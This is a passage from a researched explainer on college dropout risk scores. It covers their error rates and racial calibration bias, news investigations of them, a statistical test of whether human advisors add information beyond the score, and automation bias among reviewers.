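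This defence works best for students who come in. Suppose 30 of Martin's 80 flagged students book an appointment on their own. He can read their transcripts and ask them how things are going, and the score will add little. The other 50 have not contacted him. Reading the transcripts of all 400 students at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours, and would not show him who had stopped logging in this month. Even a mediocre score could help him decide whom to contact first.

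How much an advisor loses by ignoring the score depends on how many of the flagged students he would find without it. If his own list of students with failing grades already contains 70 of the 80 flagged students, the score adds only ten names, but if his list contains 20 of them, the score adds 60. An office can make this comparison in an afternoon, and would learn more from it than from asking advisors whether they like the software. It would still need to know how often the extra flags are right and whether anyone has time to act on them. One advisor whom Kyte and colleagues interviewed wanted to check in with students more often but had too many to do so.

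Rejecting one score is also different from giving up on all of them. An advisor who opens the file of the student with a 3.9, finds nothing wrong and closes the flag has used independent judgement. If the same advisor then stops looking at the bands, the next flagged student gets no review, even if the advisor had a good reason to doubt the software.

On an optional dashboard, a student's score can go unread all term without anyone noticing. Institutions can make this less likely by assigning each warning to a particular person. The University of South Carolina, for example, sends every class-absence alert to the student's own advisor, who tries to reach the student by email, text or phone for up to two weeks before closing the case.

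## How often are the scores wrong, and can a reviewer tell?

A single score that looks absurd, such as a high-risk rating for a student with a 3.9 average, is weak evidence about a model, though advisors who distrust risk scores often remember such a case. Measuring the error rate requires counting many cases, and even a fairly good model can be wrong about most of the students it flags.

### Reading one flag

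Suppose a college has 1,000 students, of whom 100 will leave. Its model flags 70 of those 100 and wrongly flags 135 (15%) of the 900 who will stay. Advisors therefore receive 205 flags, and 30 students leave without being flagged.

Sensitivity is the share of leavers the model flags, here 70%. Specificity is the share of stayers it does not flag, here 85%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 70 out of 205, or 34%. Precision matters most to an advisor, who sees the flag but does not know whether the student will leave.

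A flagged student at this college will probably stay, but is more likely to leave than an unflagged one. About a third of flagged students leave, compared with 10% of all students and about 4% of unflagged students (30 out of 795). If Martin's flags were this accurate, then without help about 27 of his 80 flagged students would leave and 53 would stay. About 12 of his 320 unflagged students would also leave.

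Precision also depends on how common leaving is. If *b* is the share of students who leave, then:

precision = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

If 300 of the 1,000 students were going to leave, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 210 and wrongly flag 105, so its precision would be 67%. A college therefore can't assume that a model's flags will be right as often on its own campus as they were elsewhere.

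Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model when few students leave. The model in the example is correct for 835 of the 1,000 students, but a model that flagged nobody would be correct for 900. In *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in the records of 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine. At the end of the first year, predicting that nobody would drop out was 86.9% accurate, and their best model was only 90.2% accurate.

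A better measure is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen student who left as riskier than one who stayed, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On this measure the Irvine model scored 0.76 after one term, 0.83 after a year and 0.91 after two years. Some of the later improvement probably came from students who had already begun to leave. After two years, the most important predictor was the number of terms a student had enrolled in, which is lower for anyone who has skipped a term. Later flags are more reliable but leave advisors less time to help.

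### Moving the threshold

A college can change the mix of errors by moving the threshold. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible figures for the same model.

| Threshold | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Leavers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 76 | 40 | 53% | 60 |
| Original | 205 | 70 | 34% | 30 |
| Lower | 355 | 85 | 24% | 15 |

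Lowering the threshold adds 150 flags and finds 15 more leavers. Only one in ten of the extra flags is correct, no better than picking students at random. The extra flags may still be worthwhile if each leads to a text message, but probably not if each leads to a 45-minute meeting. If staff use flags to steer students out of a major, a false positive harms the student.

Mathematica's *Identifying Students At Risk Using Prior Performance Versus a Machine Learning Algorithm* compares simple flags, based on a pupil's earlier problems at school, with an algorithm that used a wide range of data. The two were about equally accurate when they flagged the same percentage of pupils, which supports the advisors who prefer their own lists. Unlike the flags, the algorithm could rank pupils, so a district with little staff time could pick out the 10% at greatest risk.

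### When the same score means different things

A model is calibrated if its scores match the rates at which students leave, so that about 38% of students with a risk score of 0.38 leave. A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups. For example, two groups might have equal numbers of students with that score, with 30% leaving in the first group and 46% in the second. The average is 38%, but an advisor who treats the two groups alike will overestimate the risk in the first and underestimate it in the second.

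Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, looked for this problem in Virginia's community colleges. They built one model to predict whether a student would earn at least a C in a course, and another to predict whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model used race. They tested the first on 754,209 course enrolments from 2019 and the second on 62,618 students who had started in 2012–13.

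A college might flag the students with the lowest 30% of predicted scores. In the course model, 53.8% of the White students in this range passed, compared with 47.2% of the Black students. In the degree model, the figures were 4.1% and 3.4%. If the same threshold applied to everyone, some Black students would therefore miss out on help while White students at lower risk received it.

Researchers measured the size of the bias by replacing flagged White students with unflagged Black students until both flagged groups had the same success rate. With only the bottom tenth flagged, the corrected course model would have flagged 23.3% more Black students and 14% fewer White students. A college can't use this method to correct current flags, because it requires knowing which students succeeded.

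The bias varied with the model and the threshold. In the journal version of the paper, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) report that the degree model's bias was more than five times as large when they flagged the bottom tenth as when they flagged the bottom half. The course model's bias was larger when they flagged the bottom half. The models differed even though one team built both from the same colleges' data, so an audit of another institution's model is a poor substitute for auditing one's own.

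Missing history was part of the cause. In the working paper, bias was more than twice as large among first-term students as among returning students, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. Adding race to the course model reduced its bias, but adding it to the degree model slightly increased the bias.

Other studies seem to point the opposite way. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, used a nationally representative survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. From the 15,244 who attended four-year colleges, they tested four types of model on their ability to predict a bachelor's degree, using 27 common predictors. The models were right about 77% of students on average. One of them, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), made these errors:

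| Group | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

The model was too pessimistic about Black and Hispanic students who graduated, and it missed almost two-thirds of the White students who did not. (Gándara and colleagues treat graduation as the positive result, so their "false negative" is a false positive in the terms used here.)

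A model can make more false positives in one group and still underestimate that group's risk. For example, a calibrated model might give every student a 10% or 50% risk of leaving, and the college might flag everyone at 50%. In group A, 20 of 100 students have the high score. Ten of them stay, as do 72 of the other 80, so the college has wrongly flagged 10 of the 82 students who stay, or 12%. In group B, 60 of 100 students have the high score. Thirty of them stay, as do 36 of the other 40, so the college has wrongly flagged 30 of the 66 who stay, or 45%.

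The scores mean the same thing in both groups, and the false positive rates differ only because more of group B is at high risk. If 60% of group B's flagged students leave, the score understates their risk, but the false positive rate is still 40%. Bird and colleagues found this combination in Virginia, where their models seemed to overstate Black students' risk by the usual error rates but understated it at the threshold.

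Which error matters more depends on what the college does with the flags. If a flag brings an offer of help, extra false positives send more help to Black and Hispanic students, as Gándara and colleagues point out, although staff may start to expect less of them. If the college uses the same predictions for admissions, those errors can keep out students who would have graduated.

Gándara and colleagues tried four technical corrections, and the most effective reduced the gaps without closing them. Leaving race out doesn't reliably fix the problem either, because other data can stand in for it, as the University of Oregon argued and as Gándara and colleagues explain in Brookings' *Using AI to Predict Student Success in Higher Education*. The size of the problem also varies by institution. At Irvine, Glandorf and colleagues found that their model ranked students about equally well across groups,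 and slightly better for underrepresented minorities. They did not test whether a given score meant the same thing in each group.

### Two investigations by The Markup

The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, drew public attention to race in student risk scores in 2021. Feathers, in *Major Universities Using Race High Impact Predictor Student Success*, used data from four large public universities to examine EAB's Navigate software, which more than 500 universities used. Black students received high-risk scores at two to four times the rate of White students, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021). Nearly all the universities The Markup examined used models with race as an input.

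Texas A&M stopped giving advisors the scores and asked the vendor to remove race from future models, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Race Used as Factor for Student Risk Algorithm*. Four other universities did not answer The Markup's questions for its follow-up.

The gap in high-risk scores doesn't measure how often the scores were wrong, because a calibrated model would also have given Black students more high scores if they were leaving these universities at higher rates. Judging the models requires data on outcomes. Unequal scores alone also can't establish the MacArthur Foundation's claim that the software pushed Black students out of mathematics and science. It is easy to see how that could happen, however, because the score estimated a student's risk of dropping out if they stayed in their chosen major.

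The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) found that predictions about pupils in Wisconsin's school system were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. The figure presumably refers only to pupils whom the system marked as high risk, because if it covered all predictions, reversing every one would have made them right nearly three-quarters of the time.

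Wisconsin's threshold of 78.5 would produce many false alarms even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, because it could put a pupil with a 70% chance of graduating on time in the high-risk band. But the false-alarm rate of nearly 75% is close to the most that a calibrated system with this threshold could produce, so some scores may also have been too low.

The state's education department defended the system by saying it predicted the future in order to change course in the present, PBS Wisconsin reported. On that view, some false alarms could be successes, since a pupil who graduated because of timely help would look like a wrong prediction. That depends on whether the flags led to effective help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined this question with nearly a decade of data.

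When the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores that October, it described the decision in a letter to districts as a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs. The department did not mention accuracy or race in the letter. Two Black pupils, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, wrote in The Markup that they had learned about the scores only from its reporter. Newton objected that the words "high risk" do not motivate a struggling student.

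### What a reviewer can check in the file

Errors in the data are the easiest to find. Wisconsin's scores relied on the previous year's attendance, discipline, school moves and test results, so a pupil who stopped attending in September could still be rated low risk. Because the spring 2020 tests were cancelled during the pandemic, the state used sixth-grade test results in the 2020–21 scores for eighth-graders. A teacher who can see the date of each input can allow for outdated data.

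Pupils with too little data received no score. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction warned that a blank did not mean a pupil was safe and told schools to find out why the score was missing. An advisor who works down a list sorted by risk could easily overlook those pupils.

A model can also predict the wrong outcome accurately. At Irvine, a dropout was anyone who had not graduated and had taken no courses at that university for four terms in a row, so a student who transferred and graduated elsewhere would count as a dropout. The Virginia degree model has a similar weakness, because it counted only degrees and certificates from the state's community colleges. Wisconsin's "dropout" score also covered pupils who would graduate late, according to the state's Department of Public Instruction.

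Martin can set aside the flag on a student who plans to transfer, but he can't know whether the model counts transfers as failures unless someone has told him. A plain definition of the outcome next to the score would help him more than a more precise score.

### Factors are not causes

Some software lists the factors behind a score. For Leah, the list would contain her few logins and her unpaid balance. The list accurately describes the calculation, and Martin can ask about both factors. But a factor that predicts leaving may not cause it, as EAB warns its customers.

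Wisconsin advised schools that they could use an intervention designed to improve attendance when a high-risk pupil had low attendance. This makes sense if missing lessons is what puts the pupil at risk. If the pupil is absent because of illness or a job, the school needs to deal with that first.

In the Irvine study, the most important predictor at enrollment was whether students were still learning English, and those who were had a lower risk of dropping out. This doesn't imply that knowing less English helps students stay enrolled. Glandorf and colleagues note that most of their predictors are hard or impossible to change, and that a factor's importance depends on what else is in the model. High-school grades mattered much less once college grades were available, but they had not necessarily become irrelevant. An advisor therefore shouldn't rule out a problem because it is missing from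 the list of important predictors.

### Showing uncertainty

A risk score is an estimate, and Leah's true risk might be nearer 0.30 or 0.45 than 0.38. A margin of error is meant to show this uncertainty. Wisconsin used margins of error to set its risk bands, so "moderate" could mean either that a pupil was near the threshold or that the state had only an imprecise estimate. When a new test widened the margins in 2016–17, more pupils fell into the moderate band.

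In *AdVizor*, Weagant, Zhao and colleagues tried a richer display at Ontario Tech University in Canada. Their tool generates many possible sets of grades for the courses a student plans to take. For each set, a model estimates the chance that the student will still be enrolled the following semester. The advisor sees a cloud of dots between "Withdraw" and "Success", and can select dots to see which grades they represent.

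Four advisors, each with at least five years of experience, used the tool in ten mock sessions with students playing invented characters. One advisor tried several course combinations for a student with low grades. With five courses, some dots spread towards "Withdraw", so the advisor looked for a combination that kept every dot on the successful side without requiring unrealistically high grades. This is a better use of a prediction than reading out a risk band, because it let the advisor compare possible plans.

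The display was harder to read than its designers had hoped. After a 10- to 20-minute tutorial, advisors still needed a researcher's help early in six of the ten sessions. Three of the four advisors said the tool confirmed their own deductions and gave them more credibility, and all four said they would use such a system.

Agreement of this kind does not show that the advisors could spot a bad prediction. The characters were invented, so nobody could check the advice against what happened, and Weagant and colleagues did not plant errors or compare sessions with and without the tool. The cloud also shows only part of the uncertainty. Its dots differ because the grades differ, but the same model scores all of them. If that model, trained on records from 2003 to 2015, overestimates the chances of today's students, the whole cloud will sit too far towards "Success" and look just as convincing.

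### Errors that appear only in the totals

A reviewer who checks a student's file can catch a wrong balance, an old test result, a planned transfer or a recent change missing from the data. Students who leave without having been flagged are harder to find, because a reviewer who works through flags never opens their files. In the example of 1,000 students, a reviewer would have to read about 26 unflagged files, on average, to find one student who leaves.

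Reviewers cannot discover that a model is badly calibrated for a group by reading individual files, however carefully they read. Suppose Martin has 20 flagged students from one group, all with a risk score of 0.38, and their true risk is 0.45. He should expect about nine to leave instead of the seven or eight that the scores imply, but chance alone could easily change the number by two. Among 2,000 such students across several years, about 900 would leave instead of 760, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

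A college can make this comparison even if the vendor keeps the model secret. Bird and colleagues point out that most of their analysis needs only the predicted scores and the students' outcomes, and they suggest that colleges ask vendors for the raw scores. But the comparison can mislead once advisors have acted on the flags. If advising keeps some high-risk students enrolled, their scores will look too pessimistic afterwards. If one group gets more help, a model that was calibrated for both groups will appear biased against the group that got more help.

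## Do advisors add information that the score lacks?

No database at Leah's university recorded her night shifts. Martin learned about them by asking, and the best reason to have a person review the score is that they can find out such things. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes a similar case for hospital emergency rooms, where staff may know things about a patient that the recorded data omit. If the missing information matters, a more sophisticated algorithm trained on the same data can't make up for it. An institution should therefore ask whether adding human judgement improves the results of the best algorithm it can run, which is possible even if the algorithm outperforms people on average.

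The most detailed evidence about advisors comes from Georgia State's trial of intensive advising. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports that the advising improved graduation and persistence there but not across all eleven participating universities. Of the 1,037 students in the Georgia State trial, 520 got the intensive advising. Over four years, five advisors (three at any one time) used the list of 20 possible actions to log 5,269 meetings with those students, and added 1,888 comments.

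The advisors could see each student's predicted support level in EAB's software. Schechtman and colleagues analysed the logs but did not have those predictions, so they could not study whether an advisor had followed a score or overridden it. They asked more broadly whether the advisors' actions drew on anything that a score built from administrative data could not have used.

### Three conditions for expert targeting

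Suppose Martin advises Leah to swap her 8 a.m. class for an afternoon one because she works nights. Schechtman and colleagues would call this action "expertly targeted" if it met three conditions. To state them, let *S*(*a*, *u*) be the chance of a good outcome among students with the same recorded data, where *a* is 1 if the advisor takes the action and 0 if not, and *u* is 1 if the student works nights and 0 if not.

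1. The action helps: *S*(1, 1) > *S*(0, 1). Leah is more likely to do well with the later class than without it.
2. The advisor chose it because of the context: P(*a* = 1 | *u* = 1) > P(*a* = 1 | *u* = 0). Martin would have been less likely to suggest the swap to a student with the same data who slept at night.
3. It helps because of that context: *S*(1, 1) − *S*(0, 1) > *S*(1, 0) − *S*(0, 0). The swap does more for Leah than it would for the student who sleeps at night.

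These are claims about cause and effect. *S*(0, 1) is the chance Leah would have had if Martin had said nothing, and nobody observes that.

An advisor who gives everyone the same advice, or just follows the software's suggestions, fails the second condition. An advisor who recommends a course where everyone gets an A fails the third, because it made no difference which students received the recommendation.

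The answer also depends on how detailed the log entries are. If Martin recommends a schedule to every student he meets, "recommended a schedule" is not a targeted action, even if he built each schedule around the student's job, health and interests.

### Two colleges with identical records

Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of data on actions and outcomes can establish expert targeting. Their proof constructs two situations that produce the same data, though only one involves expertise.

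At the first college, 400 of 800 students have a difficulty that is not in the records. The advisors notice it and act for all 400. They also act for 200 of the other 400, chosen at random. Students succeed only if an advisor acts for them, and the action works for every student who has the difficulty and for half of those who don't.

Advisors at the second college choose 600 of 800 students at random. The action works for five in six of them, also at random, and again nobody succeeds without it. Both colleges end up with these records:

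| | Student succeeded | Student did not succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor acted | 500 | 100 |
| Advisor did not act | 0 | 200 |

Advisors at the first college used expert judgement in 400 cases, and advisors at the second used it in none. Data on more students would not help to tell the colleges apart, because the proportions would stay the same. Telling them apart requires finding out why the advisors acted, for example by reading their notes.

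The records can show whether actions and outcomes are associated among students with the same recorded data. If advisors are targeting expertly, there should be an association, unless two opposite effects cancel exactly. But an association doesn't prove that advisors are targeting expertly. It means that, for at least some students, the action changed the outcome, the advisor used information outside the data, or both. If the action worked, advisors who chose students at random would also produce an association.

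### Swapping the actions

To look for the pattern, Schechtman and colleagues adapted a test from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). That paper used the test to examine whether emergency physicians know something that a common risk score for patients with gastrointestinal bleeding does not capture. The researcher pairs people with nearly identical recorded data, then tosses a coin for each pair and swaps the two actions if it lands heads. Repeating this process many times produces a collection of swapped data sets. If the actions carry no information beyond the recorded data, the real data set should look like the swapped ones.

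Suppose seven pairs of students have matching records, and in each pair only one student made a degree plan with an advisor. Each student's grade point average (GPA) that term is either high or low. A student counts as an error if they have a plan and a low GPA, or no plan and a high GPA.

| Pair | With a plan | Without a plan | Errors as recorded | Errors if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of pairs 1–5 | High GPA | Low GPA | 0 | 2 |
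| Pair 6 | High GPA | High GPA | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 7 | Low GPA | Low GPA | 1 | 1 |

The real data contain two errors. Swapping pair 6 or 7 changes nothing, and swapping any of the first five adds two errors. A swapped data set therefore ties with the real one only if the coin leaves all five pairs alone, which has a probability of 1 in 32. If *K* is the number of swapped data sets and *J* the number that do better than the real one, then:

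*p* = (*J* + 1) / (*K* + 1)

With 1,000 swapped data sets, about 31 would tie with the real one and none would do better. The published method breaks ties at random. A more cautious approach is to count all 31 against the advisors, which gives *p* = 32/1001, or 0.032. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the action passes. But if the student without a plan had done better in one of the first five pairs, *p* would rise to about 0.19. The result depends entirely on pairs in which the students differ in both action and outcome, and even a large data set can contain few of them.

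The original test detects only actions associated with good outcomes, which makes sense when the action is a prediction. But advisors often act because a student is in trouble, so Schechtman and colleagues also ran every test in the opposite direction, to detect actions associated with bad outcomes.

After they removed students with missing data, 424 students and 3,507 meetings remained. They paired students within the same term on what the university knew at entry, such as age, gender, school grades, test scores, college credits already earned and the family's expected financial contribution. They left out race because Georgia State's early-warning systems also leave it out. One set of tests used 800 pairs and asked whether the student's GPA that term was at least 3.5, the average. Another used 700 pairs and asked whether the student was still enrolled the next term.

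### Five actions pass

With 20 actions and two directions, each outcome required 40 tests, and a few would appear significant by chance. The *p*-values below are corrected for this.

| Action | Went with | Corrected *p* | Pairs for and against | Times logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | Higher GPA | 0.03996 | 70 and 41 | 1,810 |
| Recommend a schedule | Staying enrolled | 0.03996 | 24 and 8 | 1,601 |
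| Ask the student to book an appointment | Lower GPA | 0.03996 | 76 and 45 | 1,035 |
| Discuss problems with progress to a degree | Lower GPA | 0.04995 | 63 and 35 | 666 |
| Advise the student to correct a schedule | Lower GPA | 0.04995 | 55 and 32 | 503 |

Together these five account for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the cleaned data, or 67%. Schechtman and colleagues therefore claim that two out of three actions were plausibly expertly targeted. They also tested whether actions in a student's first year were associated with enrolment or graduation after four years, but none passed the test. They suspect that the effect of a single piece of advice is no longer detectable after three years.

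Three of the five actions were associated with lower grades. The advice may have done harm, but more likely advisors gave it to students who were already struggling in ways the entry data did not show. If Martin tells Leah to correct her schedule because she is exhausted, and a student with matching entry data is sleeping well, Leah may get the lower GPA even though the advice helped her. We can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is correct.

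### What the advisors wrote

Two of the researchers read the comments on meetings in which advisors took one of the five actions, and recorded a reason only where the advisor clearly stated one. For comparison, they also read comments on three actions that had failed the test.

The most common reason by far was low engagement, which advisors cited 109 times, always when asking a student to book an appointment. Usually the student had missed an appointment or never made one. Advisors who suggested correcting a schedule most often thought the student's load was too heavy or too light (18 mentions) or saw a problem with a particular course (11). Those who discussed progress mentioned students who had fallen behind or were unsure about their major.

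These reasons suggest that the invitations didn't cause the lower grades. A student who misses an appointment is probably already at risk, and an invitation to book another seems unlikely to lower anyone's GPA.

Advisors mentioned financial problems with registration, such as an unpaid balance, 56 times. In 52 of those mentions, the problem was a reason for telling a student to address financial issues, an action that failed the test, so those mentions don't support the actions that passed. Schechtman and colleagues suggest that the university's own data might predict these registration holds, or that the holds stop mattering once the student has paid.

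The evidence that advisors add information the score lacks is stronger in their individual comments than in the totals. One student had a health condition that made walking long distances difficult, so the advisor looked for classes close together. Another was at college mainly because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go, and the advisor wanted to find courses that would inspire the student.

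Two comments about mathematics courses show advisors weighing what students told them. One student felt uncomfortable in a course and wanted to retake it in the summer. The advisor agreed to a withdrawal because the student had managed summer classes before. Another student wanted a break from mathematics but needed more credits to stay on track, so the advisor pressed the student to take the course. Both students wanted to put off mathematics, but they got opposite advice because their circumstances differed. A risk score could not have made that distinction because it doesn't recommend courses.

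### How much of the 67% holds up?

The 67% figure is the share of actions that belong to a type for which expertise is possible, because it counts every use of an action that passed. If asking a student to book an appointment passes because advisors chose well in a few hundred cases, all the other cases also count as expertly targeted. The share of actions that advisors actually targeted with expertise could therefore be far lower.

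Of the five actions, recommending a schedule gives the weakest evidence that advisors add information. Advisors gave a reason for it 243 times, and every time the reason was that the student had asked. Students who ask about next term's schedule are probably planning to enroll next term, so the action would be associated with staying enrolled even if the advisor's recommendation were useless. Schechtman and colleagues accept this point, but they also found 81 comments in which the advisor had clearly tailored the schedule to the student, and they consider that a large undercount. Tailoring is good evidence of judgement, but the test measured only whether the advisor recommended a schedule.

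The statistical result for this action is also fragile. It rests on 32 of the 700 pairs, which split 24 to 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in a given direction about 0.35% of the time. That is above the cut-off, which is 0.05/40, or 0.125%, with 40 tests and only one success. The published *p*-value is lower because none of the 1,000 swapped data sets happened to count as better than the real one.

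One of the five advisors, Advisor 1, ticked only ten of the 20 actions during the study, even when the comments described others. Schechtman and colleagues repeated the tests without that advisor's students and describe the results as unchanged, but in their table the corrected *p*-value for recommending a schedule rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The GPA results in the same table match the main results to six decimal places for all 20 actions. This is very unlikely with a different group of students, so the table probably repeats the main GPA results by mistake.

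Developing a degree plan has a different weakness. The advisors logged it more than any other action, but it passed only when the GPA threshold was 3.5, and failed at 2.75, 3.0, 3.25, 3.75 and 4.0. The comments can't help much either, since they give a reason for it only six times in 2,384 meetings. (The table of results shows lower counts, apparently because it counts an action once per student per term.)

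Without these two actions, the share falls from 67% to 26%. Correcting schedules and discussing progress also failed when the researchers added back the students whose transfer status was missing. Asking a student to book an appointment, which makes up 12% of the total, was the only action that passed every published version of the GPA test.

An action can also fail the test when advisors do use context. Advisors gave much the same reasons for adjusting a student's balance of courses as for correcting a schedule, yet only schedule corrections passed. The use of context is even harder to detect in rare actions. Advisors referred students to disability services only twice, so no realistic amount of swapping could show whether they had chosen the right two students. For these reasons, neither 12% nor 26% is the better estimate of how often the advisors used their judgement, and the data don't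 support any precise figure.

### Missing from which score?

The biggest problem with the inference is that the test matches students on data from when they were 18. Two students who looked alike then may have GPAs of 3.8 and 2.1 by their third year, and the test would still treat them as a matched pair. An advisor who warned the student with the 2.1 about progress would appear to know something that the university's data lacked, even though the university already had the grades on record.

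Georgia State's current scores use grades, and a live score at another institution might add logins or missed payments. The test therefore shows, at most, that advisors knew more than a score calculated on the day the student arrived. Schechtman and colleagues say they left out data that changed from term to term because the test was not designed for it. Also matching students on the previous term's GPA would still be a useful and much harder test.

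The comments suggest the same problem. For the three actions associated with lower grades, the researchers counted 234 reasons. Of these, 125 were low engagement, failure to register or a financial problem with registration, and booking and registration systems would contain most of that information. Only seven were personal circumstances such as illness, family hardship or transport. But another 26 concerned the student's choice of major and 18 the student's workload, which often depend on plans and commitments that an advisor would learn about only through conversation.

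A missed appointment may count as contextual information today only because nobody has connected the booking system to the model. Connecting them would remove this part of the advisors' advantage. An advisor's knowledge of why the student missed the appointment is harder to replace. Schechtman and colleagues also point out that the reasons were too varied for a few more variables to cover, and that students may not want their university to store such details as data.

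However, advisors gave a reason in the comments for only about 6% of their uses of the five actions, and roughly half of those reasons were the student requests for schedules. Advisors are more likely to comment when something unusual has happened, so the recorded cases may make advising look more personal than it usually was.

Advisors logged what prompted each meeting, such as an alert, a regular appointment or a request from the student. Repeating the test without the meetings that students requested would make it much easier to separate the effect of good advice from that of student motivation. Using only meetings prompted by an alert would come closer to measuring how well advisors review flags.

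### Does it matter who the advisor is?

Advisors with the same training and software worked very differently. Advisor 1 pasted a standard template into 76% of comments and often noted that they had checked the markers in EAB's software. Advisor 1 mentioned these markers or similar benchmarks in 495 comments, Advisor 2 in one and Advisor 3 in four. Advisors 1 and 2 wrote mostly about courses and degree requirements. Advisor 3 wrote more about students' feelings, motives and lives outside class, and the topics varied more from one meeting to the next.

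In a fuller version of their paper, Schechtman and colleagues compared graduation among these advisors' students, using data on 745 students across both arms of the trial. Advisor 3's students seemed to benefit most from the programme, followed by Advisor 2's and Advisor 1's. Two statistical methods gave the same order, but the differences were not significant. Even if they were larger, it would be hard to separate the effect of an advisor's style from everything else about the person with only three advisors.

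Later descriptions of the study make stronger claims. Schechtman and colleagues wrote in their November 2025 conference abstract that the more holistic style "is associated with improved graduation rates". *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, cites the study as finding that advising style shaped student outcomes. The study hints at such an effect but does not measure it, though the idea is plausible and fits the view that advisors add most by learning things the software can't.

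Advisors' discretion can also let in bias. To check, the researchers used the entry data to predict which students received each of the five actions, then added race and ethnicity, which did not improve the predictions. This is mildly reassuring about who received which kind of advice, but two students with the same action logged may have received advice of very different quality.

### Who predicts better?

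Another way to find out whether advisors know something the score lacks is to ask them for predictions and compare these with the model's. This measures a different skill from choosing the right help, which an advisor could do well even while predicting badly.

In *An application of participatory action research in advising-focused learning analytics* (2018), advisors and researchers worked together to compare the advisors' and the model's predictions of how students would do in particular courses with the actual results. They then classified what the advisors knew about risk and looked for ways to use that knowledge to improve the model. Disagreements are useful in such a project because advisors who repeatedly foresee failures that the model misses may be relying on information that should be in the data.

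*Human versus Machine* compared how well advisors and an algorithm predicted the quality of the colleges that high-achieving, lower-income students in a national college advising programme would attend. The advisors did slightly better overall, but their advantage came mainly from some of the students. An average can therefore hide both the cases where an advisor adds a lot and those where the algorithm would do just as well. The result may not apply to predicting dropout, because choosing a college is a different event and one that students often discuss with their advisor in advance.

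*Computer or teacher who predicts dropout best* provides the closest comparison on dropout, from an upper secondary vocational programme in the Netherlands. Nine teachers predicted which of 95 new students would leave within the year, once at the start and again after ten weeks. At the start, the teachers predicted better than the algorithms because they picked out students very likely to leave whom the algorithms could not identify. After ten weeks both had improved, but the algorithms predicted better. With only 95 students, a few correct guesses could change which did better, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

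If the pattern is general, a person's judgement adds most in the first weeks, when the model has little data. But that is also when an advisor with 400 students is least likely to know any of them, whereas the nine teachers were making predictions for only 95 students in total.

The most useful result for a college is that a ranking based on both the teachers' predictions and those of one algorithm found a larger share of the students who left than either did alone, although its flags were not more often correct. Suppose that 30 of 100 students will leave. A model flags 40 students, of whom 20 leave, and teachers name 12 more, of whom 6 leave. The combined list finds 26 of the 30 leavers instead of 20, and half of its flags are still correct, but staff have 12 more students to see.

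## When does review become rubber-stamping?

An advisor can improve on a risk score only by forming their own judgement of the student. An advisor may know a student well and still accept a high score without using that knowledge. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is discounting a sound prediction, often after seeing the model make a mistake.

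No published study appears to have measured how often retention advisors rubber-stamp risk scores. Schechtman and colleagues came closest, but they did not have the predictions the advisors saw. The evidence on over-reliance comes from other kinds of work, and much of it is from studies of people with no stake in the decision. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Advisors resemble the experts, but an advisor with 80 flags to clear may start to rush through them, as a worker paid by the task might.

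### Why a reviewer accepts the score

**Anchoring.** A number that people see first tends to pull their own estimate towards it. Researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the reviewer's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. Suppose Martin reads Leah's file without the score and puts her risk at 20%. He then sees the model's 38% and settles on 29%, so *w* is 9/18, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the score, and 1 would mean he adopted it.

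Moving towards the score can be sensible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight of about 0.5 as generally reasonable when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the reviewer's own estimate. But an advisor who works from a list of flags sees the score before opening the file and never makes an initial estimate. Martin's 29% could then be his own view or the model's 38% adjusted down slightly, and he might not know which it is.

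Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI's estimates improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct assessment. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

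The experts judged half of the images under time pressure. On those images, they gave the AI's number more weight and made larger errors when they followed bad advice, though they did not abandon correct assessments more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure seems likely to have a similar effect in advising, since an advisor who spends 30 seconds on a file has time to read little beyond the score.

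Fear of blame gives cautious advisors a reason to accept flags they privately think are wrong. If an advisor closes a flag and the student leaves, the software holds a record that he dismissed a warning. If he accepts the flag and the student would have stayed anyway, nobody will find out that the contact was unnecessary. Managers make that reason stronger when they reprimand staff for using the software too little, as some did at the university Jones studied.

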